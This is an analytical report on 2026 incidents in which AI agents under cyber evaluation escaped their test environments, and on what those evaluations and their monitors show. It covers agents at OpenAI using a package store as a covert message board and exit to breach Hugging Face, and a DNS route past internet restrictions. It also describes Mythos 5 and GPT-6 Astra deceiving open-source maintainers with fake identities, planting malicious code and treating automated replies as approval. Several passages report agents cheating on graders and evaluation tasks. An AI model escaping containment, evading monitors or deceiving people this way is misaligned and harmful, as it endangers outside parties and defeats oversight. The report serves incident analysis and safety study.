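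### The criticism of Irregular's account

Security experts objected to the post-mortem soon after it appeared. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out that the firm doesn't give the total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, adds in the article that the post contains no dates, names nobody as responsible for the corrective measures and sets no criteria for others to verify them. Outside readers therefore have nothing to test, which seems to be the most damaging objection.

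Woodward also sees a contradiction. Irregular describes the disclosures as one underlying issue and "not materially separate incidents", but later links internet access to many different incidents at multiple organisations. He argues, correctly, that several incidents can share a root cause without becoming a single incident, and this matters to the organisations whose systems the models entered. The contradiction is less certain, because the later passage may refer to cases outside Irregular's environment, such as the AISI exercise or the break-in at Hugging Face.

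Woodward's third objection concerns the clash of names, for which he finds three explanations in Irregular's post. Irregular attributes the clash to human oversight, notes that the domain was not widely known, and warns that new domains can appear after designers finish an exercise. Woodward insists that only one of these can be the cause. The first two could both be true, because a careless check is more likely to miss an obscure website. But he is right that the remedy depends on the cause. Irregular plans to recheck names continuously, which would have helped with the original clash only if the domain was newer than the exercise.

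The Record appears mistaken in one of its own criticisms, that Irregular did not say whether the affected third parties had heard from it. The available version of Irregular's post says the firm ensured they were notified.

In its post, Irregular explained its timing by saying that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers". But Google, which had known since late July that its model was involved, did not comment publicly until September. The critics could not have known about this discrepancy. Elsewhere in the post, Irregular refers more cautiously to "some of the relevant parties". Readers in August could easily have concluded that three laboratories were affected, when the firm knew of at least four.

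Irregular gives practical reasons why it did not notice the fault. It runs at least thousands of simulations across several models before a release, usually within 48 to 72 hours, and it varies the parameters between experiments. The incidents were rare and often came after hundreds of turns. Because the model's task is to attack, ordinary monitoring tools also flag most of its legitimate activity. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that a testing company should have solved this problem before offering the service.

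The short turnaround explains why nobody read every transcript. It is a weaker excuse for the open connection, because Irregular used the environment for months and could have checked the network between jobs, although changes in the parameters would have required further checks. The logs are hard to interpret when a monitor has to separate permitted attacks from forbidden ones. But in an environment that should be offline, any successful connection to a public address is a sign of trouble, whatever the model is doing with it.

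Irregular also argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, since real attackers use the internet. That may well be true, but it is not relevant to these runs, whose prompts ruled out such access.

### How the fault lasted from January to July

In its July account, Anthropic dated the earliest incident to April, but a January run has since been discovered. If the same fault was present throughout, the problem's known duration is about six months. The environment also produced the Google incidents in May, and neither Irregular nor its customers recognised the pattern during those months.

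Anthropic assumed that the environment had no internet access and said so in its prompt. Most of its cybersecurity evaluations run offline, and the prompts usually mention it, so this statement may have been standard wording. Irregular evidently regarded internet access as something it could grant or withhold to suit an exercise. With such different habits, the two companies could easily have believed that they agreed on the setting without discussing it. This is a guess, but it fits Irregular's first proposed remedy, a clearer process for documenting each exercise's setup and assumptions and agreeing on them with the customer.

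Nobody noticed the fault for months. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, which prompted Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, identified the three incidents the next day, and informed Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July and Google at about the same time. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

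Anthropic says it would have helped the companies find the problem sooner if they had carefully validated every internet access path before the evaluations and monitored the logs in real time. It adds that both sides could have reviewed transcripts or network records more thoroughly.

The first check would have had to cover every machine and account that the model could take over, which in an attack exercise may be most of them. In the exercise with the matching company name, the model's own container had direct internet access, so a single attempt to reach an outside address from there would have exposed the fault. But the research model and the model in the January run reached the internet through the target machines, and Mythos 5 used credentials that it found during the task. In these three cases, a tester who tried the connection only from the model's starting point might have found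 nothing and declared the environment sealed.

Other measures would have prevented only some of the incidents. Searching for the fictional company's name might have prevented the attacks on the real company with that name. An alarm for an unreachable target or a working exit command could have ended the research model's run and the January run before they went wrong. None of these measures would have closed the internet connection, so Mythos 5 might still have published its package. It reached the internet within about 30 actions, and no broken target explained its search.

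Anthropic and Irregular split responsibility for the checks. Irregular built the network and the targets, while Anthropic supplied the model, the prompt and the harness with the faulty exit command. Each had information the other needed to notice the problem, since Anthropic knew its prompt told the model it was offline and Irregular could test whether that was true. Anthropic has chosen to approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. This avoids an argument over blame, but it also means Anthropic's July account contains little about what the two companies had agreed.

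All three companies that have published detailed accounts now plan to make more of these agreements explicit. OpenAI has announced a review of how it agrees on scope with outside testers, how it assesses requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and what it expects on isolation, monitoring, stop conditions and incident reporting. Anthropic has set requirements that partners must meet before running unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Irregular is preparing a white paper on good practice and setting up an internal team to challenge its own assumptions about containment. None of the companies specified in these announcements who will confirm that an environment matches the written agreement.

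The nonprofit METR is independently investigating Anthropic's four incidents. According to Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, the initial agreement lasts eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. METR may read transcripts from outside the incident period, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. This should let METR examine what Anthropic believed about the test environment as well as what the models did, but Anthropic has announced no comparable access to Irregular's staff or records.

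METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says this report covers the company's AI research and is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents. METR does not appear to have released any findings from that investigation by then, so the published explanations of the fault still come from the companies involved.

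## Why did OpenAI's sandbox without direct internet access still have a way out?

The models in Irregular's tests were told in their prompts that they had no internet connection, but they had one and used it. OpenAI's models, by contrast, had no direct internet connection when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing them on its own machines and had cut that connection. The models got out through a service that OpenAI had given them for installing software. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble since late May, and the company resumed testing four days before the break-in began.

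### A package store with its own connection

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes a research environment that gave each run its own container, a separate space on a computer where an agent could type commands, run programs and install software. Engineers controlled the network separately from the container, and the rules depended on the workload (the training or evaluation job). Some workloads were supposed to have no internet access or tools. Others could install packages or view web content through a supervised gateway called WebCache.

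Packages are ready-made pieces of software that programmers usually download from public registries. To keep its containers from contacting these registries directly, OpenAI hosted its own copy of Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog. The containers downloaded packages from this store, which could fetch them from the internet. This reduced contact with the internet and made installation more reliable, but it also gave the agents access to a machine that was online.

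In an update of 28 July, OpenAI (2026) stated that the environment for ExploitGym, the cybersecurity evaluation behind the break-in, gave the models no direct internet access. On 9 July, an agent that had already taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to go online, and OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it, which supports this statement. The agent then got out through the package store. A simple connection test from inside the sandbox would not have revealed this way out, as in some of Irregular's exercises.

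A sandbox can lack direct internet access without being isolated. OpenAI's containers had no direct connection to the internet, but they could reach a package store, Artifactory, that did. The containers were therefore isolated only if Artifactory refused everything except proper requests for packages. Agents exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to make it forward other requests.

OpenAI also meant to isolate the agents from one another, but this failed too. Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research (both AI safety organisations), spent six days at OpenAI examining the July events. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the store as a message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About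 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

### The choices that opened the path

The store served many runs at once, and as Wijk and colleagues understand it, Artifactory was not designed to keep its users apart. Agents could see what others were installing and leave messages using only the permissions needed to install a package. Later runs could also use what earlier ones left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material from the earlier activity in the store and used it to regain administrator access.

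The runs were therefore not independent trials. The agents divided up the work and reached milestones they could not have reached alone, so a run's outcome could depend on what hundreds of other runs had discovered.

Many workloads also shared the same login for the store. In May, agents used this login to build their first message board without needing a software flaw. In late June, they combined it with a flaw to make themselves administrators. A shared login also makes it harder to tell which run did what, although OpenAI intended its network controls partly to make each model's activity traceable.

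Workloads that shared the store had different network rules. A strict rule gives less protection if a workload with a looser rule can leave files in the same store. The looser rule also let agents do more than read. On 26 May, agents with WebCache access found login tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed online, used them to create a repository on the platform, and set up a relay there for requests to other sites. This took about an hour. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this to the break-in that Hugging Face later disclosed.

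OpenAI had chosen all of these settings. Its mistake was to believe that together they kept the agents isolated.

### The warnings before the break-in

An agent tried to get out through the store as early as 8 May. It had been asked to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not open without internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The escape attempt failed, but other agents had succeeded by 26 May. OpenAI reconstructed much of this history after the break-in. The table shows how it responded at the time.

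| Date in 2026 | Event | OpenAI's response at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and instances of disallowed internet access | None that OpenAI has described |
| 27 June | An alarm leads responders to agents that are using the store to exchange messages and move through the network | On-call staff advise that the run does not have to stop |
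| 4–6 July | The store crashes, and responders find that agents have gained administrator control | Responders rebuild the store and block the known route; cyber evaluations resume on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again through the rebuilt store | None until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | None until 19 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
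| 19–20 July | An alarm flags unusual activity linked to the store | OpenAI stops ExploitGym and connects its agents to the break-in |

The May sighting disproved the claim of isolation, because even one case of disallowed access means the boundary has a hole. OpenAI has not explained what the team concluded or whom it told. It concedes that agents' behaviour does not always fit its safety or security categories, which may be why the warning went no further. An agent going online to cheat on a training task can look like a problem with the model's conduct, even though it is also evidence of a gap in the network's isolation.

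On 27 June, a security tool detected systematic probing of the research network, and responders correctly traced it to ExploitGym. They also recognised that agents were using the store to exchange messages and reach other machines. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice to let the run continue. Perhaps knowing the source reassured the staff, since a cyber evaluation is supposed to produce attacks. But knowing that the traffic came from an evaluation did not establish that the agents were allowed to probe that network. The alarm came one day after the agents gained administrator access to the store and two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

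The outage in early July gave OpenAI much stronger evidence. Responders found unauthorised accounts and software in the store, took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable routes and restricted the requests that agents could make. A timestamped entry in the technical report shows the rebuilt store coming online early on 6 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the report, lists the rebuild less precisely, under 8 July.

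After these repairs, OpenAI appears to have treated the environment as isolated again. The responders had good reason to think they had closed the route they knew about, but the incident had also shown that the store could serve as an exit, and other routes through it might exist. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store failed. OpenAI does not say who made them. Their failure was weak evidence that other requests would fail too. Agents reached an outside website just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the store had come back online.

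The leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance, even though the May team had seen it in use and the June responders had identified it. Rebuilding the store happened to erase the messages, but agents had built a new board by that afternoon. The main model behind the break-in also kept what it had learned before the rebuild, because OpenAI had trained it during the weeks when agents were using the board and reaching the internet through the store. OpenAI thinks this experience probably made using the store as a message board more obvious to the model in July.

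Over the next few days, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, OpenAI still believed its agents were contained, or at least did not suspect them. It first asked about its own data, as a possible victim would.

The alarm on 19 July did not at first suggest a link either, but the next day responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the attack, and had seen the address of OpenAI's package store in its own investigation. Only evidence from another company's network showed how far the agents had got, 55 days after the first sighting.

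Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI is inconsistent about how much it concedes. Its technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its summary from the same day uses "should" instead of "could".

The list of warnings may also be incomplete. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that on 5 September OpenAI acknowledged another episode, which it had not disclosed publicly, in which its agents had written to outside websites. Outside researchers had found about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki.

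### A faulty environment or too capable a model?

One explanation is that the environment was badly designed. Agents that should have worked separately could all write to a common place without exploiting any flaw. A store that OpenAI had filled in advance and then disconnected from the internet could have had the same flaws without giving anyone a way online. The containers were a doubtful barrier too. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, written by a container specialist, argues that containers do not contain, because of vulnerabilities in the kernel, the core of the operating system. On 19 July, agents took over one of OpenAI's machines through a kernel flaw. This happened after the break-in at Hugging Face and did not contribute to it, but the flaw was already public, so the takeover is hard to call unforeseeable.

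The other explanation is that the models had become too capable for an ordinary sandbox. OpenAI writes that it had "tested and validated" the sandbox, but it doesn't describe the tests. The decisive flaws in Artifactory were unknown at the time, and agents found new ones after those were fixed. The agents then broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a separate company that had secured them for ordinary business use. Carelessness in OpenAI's research environment can't explain that break-in. OpenAI has an interest in emphasising how novel the attack was, but Hugging Face's own disclosure confirms the break-in.

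In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the outside investigators, calls it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing test environments. She argues that agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for the next hole if they have the same motives, so she wants developers to make models less motivated to cheat on tests. Her argument would hold even if OpenAI had built a better sandbox, which is a good reason to work on the models as well, though developers still have to close the holes they know about.

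The two explanations are also hard to separate because faulty environments helped shape the model. OpenAI found that during one of the training runs used to develop it, agents increasingly probed their surroundings, especially when the expected tools or internet access were missing or broken. Some were rewarded for working around the problem. OpenAI admits that unstable infrastructure and subtle misconfigurations make it difficult to ensure that every training task has a proper solution. In July, the agents had a further reason to look for workarounds because they faced ExploitGym tasks that no model had ever solved.

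On the evidence so far, the environment and the response to the warnings explain more of the failure than the models' skill does. The models' capability seems to explain how they got through the store and why the damage was so large, but not why OpenAI kept relying on isolation after May. The store had an internet connection and the agents could send it requests, so people could have recognized it as a possible exit without knowing its particular flaws. After the sighting in May, OpenAI also had evidence that some route to the internet was open.

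### The DNS gap in September

On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, another agent got past the company's internet restrictions, this time through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into network addresses. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the agent was in a training run and had to identify a person from clues in a blog post. It was supposed to search only an offline copy of the web.

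The search tool returned unrelated results, so the agent tried other search engines and then a public chatbot. The web proxy, which controlled ordinary web traffic, blocked the agent's direct request to the chatbot. But the environment's DNS service could reach the public internet, and the agent used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. After a test question about the capital of France worked, it sent 18 more. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and four asked how to get wider web access.

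As in July, the direct connection was blocked but a supporting service was still online. The September case is more clearly a misconfiguration, because OpenAI attributes it to a gap in its filtering and reports no unknown software flaw. OpenAI called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones but still important, because it was the first since security was tightened after the Hugging Face break-in. In August, OpenAI had described two layers of network isolation for high-risk workloads. Either those layers did not cover this route, or they did not yet apply to this run.

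In its safety case for the training run, a structured argument that the run was safe enough to carry out, OpenAI assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The first assumption was false, but the second held in this instance. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a human acknowledged it three minutes later.

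The run should then have stopped automatically, but it did not, and Business Standard reports that this caused confusion about whether anyone should stop it. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement. OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further.

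## What do tests run with safeguards off and little monitoring show?

AISI staff knew that their models could reach the internet because they had switched the connection on, whereas OpenAI and Irregular's customers wrongly believed that their test environments were isolated. On 25 July 2026, AISI began an evaluation to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. It ran seven models on the two ranges, for 122 runs in total, with the developers' classifiers off and no monitor designed to watch the runs in real time. In ten of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet before AISI stopped the evaluation on 28 July.

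### What the agents did

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, almost all of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

An agent overstepped its limits in nine of the Mythos 5 runs (about 21%) and one of the GPT-5.6 Sol runs (about 3%). The count of nine is inferred from AISI's totals, since both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run.

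These percentages may not apply to other tests, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a platform where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also explained how to reuse the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public view. It also made a server holding attack code in its own test environment reachable from the internet, but the setup did not work. Neither action was necessary to complete the task.

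The most serious incident involved Mythos 5 and lasted more than a day. According to AISI's technical report, the agent searched GitHub and found an open-source project that it apparently linked to the exercise by mistake. It proposed a change containing malicious code and wrote to the project's maintainers under invented names. When somebody warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong. A human maintainer refused the change. A suspicious outsider ran the code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

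Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically instructed to. AISI could not establish how far the agent understood that the people were real.

The technical report lists five possible contributing factors, which according to the law firm Pinsent Masons include the disabled safeguards, the internet access and the lack of explicit rules about what the agents must not do online. AISI had not thought such rules clearly necessary for models with alignment training. But on 21 July, four days before the evaluation began, AISI had reported that it found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating within an exercise is less serious than deceiving strangers, but this cheating was a reason to doubt that the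 models would respect unstated limits.

The incident does not show how much each factor contributed. The misconfigured prompt affected only some runs, so AISI could tell that it was not the whole cause. The internet connection was open and the classifiers were off in every run, so comparing runs does not show the effect of either setting.

### What a successful attack proves

A test without classifiers can provide firm evidence of what a model can do if the model succeeds. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a completed task proves the system has at least that much capability. The model may be able to do more, and it is less clear how far the capability carries over to other settings.

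Even a lower bound depends on the test environment. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ranges and no deliberately planted attack route. AISI had predicted that no model released that year would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

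*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems directly, though without login details. They were supposed to break into the network's outward-facing machines first. The runs therefore show what the models can do once connected inside such a network, but not whether they can get in from outside. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, the comparison between the models still holds. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

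AISI had also turned off some of Windows' built-in protection because it worked poorly on the range's virtual machines. Nobody was defending the network. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the range's design, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any well-defended organisation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the centre added that the test did not show whether a model could evade a capable security team.

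These conditions make the network easier to attack, but other limits could make the models look weaker than they are. Help Net Security notes that better software around the model, a larger budget or human guidance might improve the results. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI described the results as minimum capabilities. That description is reasonable for an attack from inside this network, but it can't be extended to attacks from outside because the models had an easier starting point.

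### What a record without alarms proves

A successful attack is evidence even if nobody monitored the test, provided that the testers later check how the model succeeded. But a claim that nothing went wrong depends on somebody having looked. In July, AISI's general monitor raised an alert only when the agent used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. The malicious code and invented identities had not triggered one.

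If the agent had not used Tor, the evaluation could well have ended without an alarm. AISI would then have had its comparison of the two ranges, and it might have had no reason to search the transcripts for attacks on outsiders.

AISI staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alarm, and within an hour they had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. But the unsanctioned behaviour had started up to three days earlier. AISI says that a monitor following each agent's actions might have flagged or blocked it sooner. AISI is now introducing such monitoring and searching past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

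AISI found no misconduct by the other five models, and this is stronger evidence than the general monitor's lack of alerts because AISI searched all 122 transcripts with automated tools and expert readers. But those models had only 44 runs, an average of about nine each. Even if the reviewers missed nothing and the runs were independent, the upper limit on a model's rate of misconduct after nine clean runs is still nearly 30% at 95% confidence. These are too few runs to call any one of the models safe under such conditions.

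### How the deployed product might behave

AISI stresses that it tested the models in configurations the public does not get. OpenAI says the same about the models that broke into Hugging Face, and it has tried to measure the difference.

After that break-in, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI compared the lightweight, generic instructions it uses for research models with the harness and system prompt (standing instructions) of its commercial product. It found that the tendency "can drop over 100x" with the commercial setup.

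The direction is plausible because OpenAI's production prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds, and a model with clear limits has less room to misread its task. Anthropic's replays of one of its Irregular runs also support this, since the model gave up quickly once its instructions included a way to end a broken exercise.

The size of the effect is much less certain. OpenAI doesn't give the original rate or the number of runs, and it calls the experiments preliminary. It attributes the result to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and to the harness of Codex, its coding product, in another. The word "can" also makes it unclear whether a hundredfold drop was typical or the best result.

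If a model compromised infrastructure in half of its runs with the basic setup, a hundredfold drop would bring the rate to 0.5%. By the rule of three, OpenAI would need about 600 runs with no compromises to support an upper limit that low at 95% confidence. If the original rate was 5%, OpenAI would need about 6,000. It may have done this many runs, but readers can't tell.

A per-run rate also isn't enough to predict what a large group of agents would do. At a rate of 0.5%, about six of the roughly 1,200 agents on the July message board would still have compromised infrastructure. Because the agents shared their discoveries, one success could have affected many more runs.

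The comparison can reassure customers who use the models with the production harness, but the Hugging Face break-in happened in internal research without it. Drawing on its own incident, AISI similarly warns that harm may come from capable agents in research or privileged settings as well as from the misuse of public products.

Two of OpenAI's other safeguards are hard to judge from its account. Its production filters would have flagged the models' work on ExploitGym as unsafe, but ExploitGym asks models to develop attacks, so the filters could also flag every honest attempt. An automatic reviewer, which uses another model to check actions that need special permission, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. That result is more relevant, but OpenAI does not report how many runs it tested or how often the reviewer flagged harmless actions.

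### An alarm that would have sounded

OpenAI also says that if its current monitor had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitor checks the models' written reasoning and actions for signs of deception, cheating and attempts to get around safeguards.

The claim leaves the timing of the alarm unclear. Agents reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July, and OpenAI dates the first confirmed disclosure of Hugging Face's internal data to the early morning of 11 July. An alarm "more than a day" before the disclosure could have come as soon as the agents got online or as late as about two days afterwards. If it came late, staff might still have protected Hugging Face, but they would have learned of the sandbox failure long after it happened.

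A test on a past incident is also easier than a test on a new one. OpenAI had studied the July transcripts closely and improved the recall of its reviews (the share of real cases they find) for this kind of behaviour. It does not say whether it used the same transcripts to develop the monitor. If it did, the result mainly shows that the monitor recognises the case it was built around. Good performance on incidents its developers had not seen would be more convincing. A figure for false alarms would also help, because a monitor that flagged every run would also have raised an alarm in time.

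OpenAI found that the models wrote openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the automatic graders, which also made detection easier. A model whose reasoning did not reveal its plans would be harder to catch this way.

Alerts help only if staff act on them, and on 27 June OpenAI's staff let the run continue after a real one. The company now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The quick alert in September's DNS incident is better evidence that the monitoring works than the retrospective test, because the incident was new, but the response was slow there too.

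OpenAI knows its systems best and holds the transcripts, so its retrospective figures are some evidence that the safeguards help. They are weaker evidence of how much the safeguards help, because the company has a commercial interest in showing that its products are safer than its research models, and the main outside review did not check the figures. METR (2026) states that OpenAI's investigation process and planned remedies were outside its scope. OpenAI's admissions, such as the advice to let the June run continue, are easier to believe because they go against its own interest.

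### Should the internet be on?

AISI connected the models it tested to the internet so that they could download tools and work under conditions like those of a capable human attacker. Without such access, a model might fail only because it lacked a tool. Irregular also argues that some tests need controlled access to be realistic. This argument is serious because underestimating a dangerous model is usually worse than overestimating it.

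The opposing view is that isolation comes first. In Semafor, Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described keeping models off the internet during testing as a matter of "basic control measures". He was speaking about Irregular's tests, where nobody had meant to provide access, so his remark applies less directly to AISI, which had made a deliberate choice.

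The software developer Simon Willison criticised that choice. He was most surprised that AISI had used no network sandboxing, and because the classifiers were also off, he found the attacks on real targets entirely unsurprising. Some of his criticism may be hindsight, and AISI did run the agents in virtual machines that kept them away from its own systems. It reports that none of them tried to break out. But the virtual machines protected AISI better than they protected people outside.

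AISI had accepted the risk, but outside volunteers who maintain free software bore part of it without knowing or agreeing to it. A human security tester normally needs the owner's permission before attacking a system, and it is hard to see why the same rule should not apply to a model under test.

An open internet connection also has disadvantages for measurement. Agents can find answers online, and as the July runs showed, they can use what earlier agents have left there. Testers can't restore the internet to its original state between runs. The live internet is of little use for measuring some realistic attack methods, such as deceiving a real maintainer, because no responsible tester could let a model complete them.

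The Zero Energy runs weaken the argument that a demanding test needs a live internet connection. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying it ran all of them with the internet off. The two Astra models built or repaired their own tools and still solved the range, which shows that an offline test can reveal very advanced capabilities. Isolation may still have lowered some results, since GPT-5.6 Sol might have done better with tools from the internet.

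Both testing organisations have since restricted network access for the models they test. Semafor reported in August that Irregular had cut off its models' internet access and did not plan to restore it until the company had a new process for containing them. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access instead of granting it by default, and it is adding finer network controls to its cyber ranges. It already used such controls in its other evaluations.

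A closed connection seems the better default, except when testers can name what the model needs from outside. Testers could often install tools beforehand so that the model doesn't have to download them. A package store with its own internet connection would be a poor substitute, as OpenAI found. Matt Fredrikson, chief executive of the testing firm Gray Swan, suggested to Semafor that following every existing best practice may no longer be enough.

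### Simulating the outside world

In September 2026, AISI reported a test in which GPT-6 Astra could attempt such attacks on a simulated internet, with no real victims and with the classifiers again switched off. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* explains that the model received a summary of earlier failed attempts at its task. It could then continue within its limits or turn to targets that AISI had not authorised.

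Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack in 29.2% of the runs. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Like Mythos 5 in July, Astra created false identities to deceive developers. It also used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews.

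Because the internet targets were simulated, AISI could safely repeat the test with new instructions stating that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on the simulated targets. Missing rules may have contributed to the July incident, but adding them did not reliably prevent such attacks by Astra, a different model.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Acting on such a vague answer was poor conduct. But a person who answered "no" might have stopped some of the attacks, so the attack rate could be lower when somebody supervises the model.

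The percentages count completed attacks, so they measure skill as well as inclination. A weaker model would have a lower rate than a stronger one that attempted attacks just as often, because more of its attempts would fail. Skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference between Astra and the older models, since AISI also found that Astra took part in a range of unsanctioned attack activities more often than they did.

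The result seems to contradict OpenAI's own finding that Astra misbehaved seriously about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated internal coding tasks. The two can both be correct, because a model may behave better across ordinary coding work and worse when it has failed at a hacking task and an attack on outsiders would help. OpenAI's figure is the one a customer needs when choosing an assistant for routine programming, while a laboratory planning another cyber evaluation needs the result on attacks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI for leaving independent findings of such attacks out of its launch announcement, though the accompanying system card described them.

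AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its test, because the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs that its surroundings were artificial. One way to check is to compare a model's behavior in the simulation with its behavior on the live internet. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted no supply-chain attack in its 35 live runs. If it attempted them at the simulated rate of 6.3%, there would still be about a 10% chance of seeing none, so the two results are compatible. The comparison is weak, however, because the simulation started from repeated failure and the live runs did not.

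The simulation also reproduced a kind of attack AISI already knew about from its July incident. AISI believes it can expand the method considerably to look for related failures, but it says that finding kinds of misconduct no earlier model has shown is an urgent, unsolved technical problem.

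## What do scores mean when tasks are broken or answers are within reach?

A capability score is usually the share of tasks that a model completes. It is a fair measure if the model can complete every task in the intended way and has no other way to pass. Broken tasks and missing tools lower the score, while leaked solutions and lenient graders raise it. A score that is too low is usually the more dangerous error. Large test sets often have both kinds of fault, and the errors don't necessarily cancel out.

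### Unsolvable tasks in ExploitGym

ExploitGym, the evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in, probably contains hundreds of tasks that have no intended solution. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) describes 898 tasks based on real flaws in ordinary programs, a browser's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. Each task gives the model a flaw and an input that triggers it, which may only crash the program. The model must turn this into an attack that runs unauthorised code, and retrieve a flag to prove that it worked.

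Wang and colleagues had proven attacks for only some of the Linux tasks, because such attacks are extremely hard to develop. Not every crash can become an attack, and they acknowledge that a model may fail because success is impossible. But a solution that nobody has written can't leak, so the lack of proven attacks for some tasks also helps keep answers out of the models' reach.

After the break-in, OpenAI reviewed its results and found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Some of these may just be very hard. But Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's developers think about 30–40% of the targets, or roughly 270 to 360 tasks, are impossible to attack through the specified flaw. If both figures are right, models have obtained the flag on at least about 70 tasks that could not be solved as intended. This is plausible, since real programs often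 have several flaws and OpenAI's version of the test accepted a correct flag however the model had obtained it.

The number of impossible tasks changes what a score means. Suppose, as an illustration, that a model solves 350 tasks:

| Tasks counted | Number | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 898 | 39% |
| Only those that some model has solved | 700 | 50% |
| All but 30%, the authors' lower estimate of impossible tasks | 629 | 56% |
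| All but 40%, their higher estimate | 539 | 65% |

The last two rows also assume that the model used the specified flaw in all 350 cases. If a developer required stronger safeguards above 45%, another invented figure, the model would score below the threshold on the first count and above it on the second. Comparisons between models are less affected, because the same impossible tasks lower every model's score in the same proportion.

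It is safer, though, to report both percentages than to drop the 198 tasks. If one of those tasks is hard rather than impossible, a reduced test would not show when a model first solves it.

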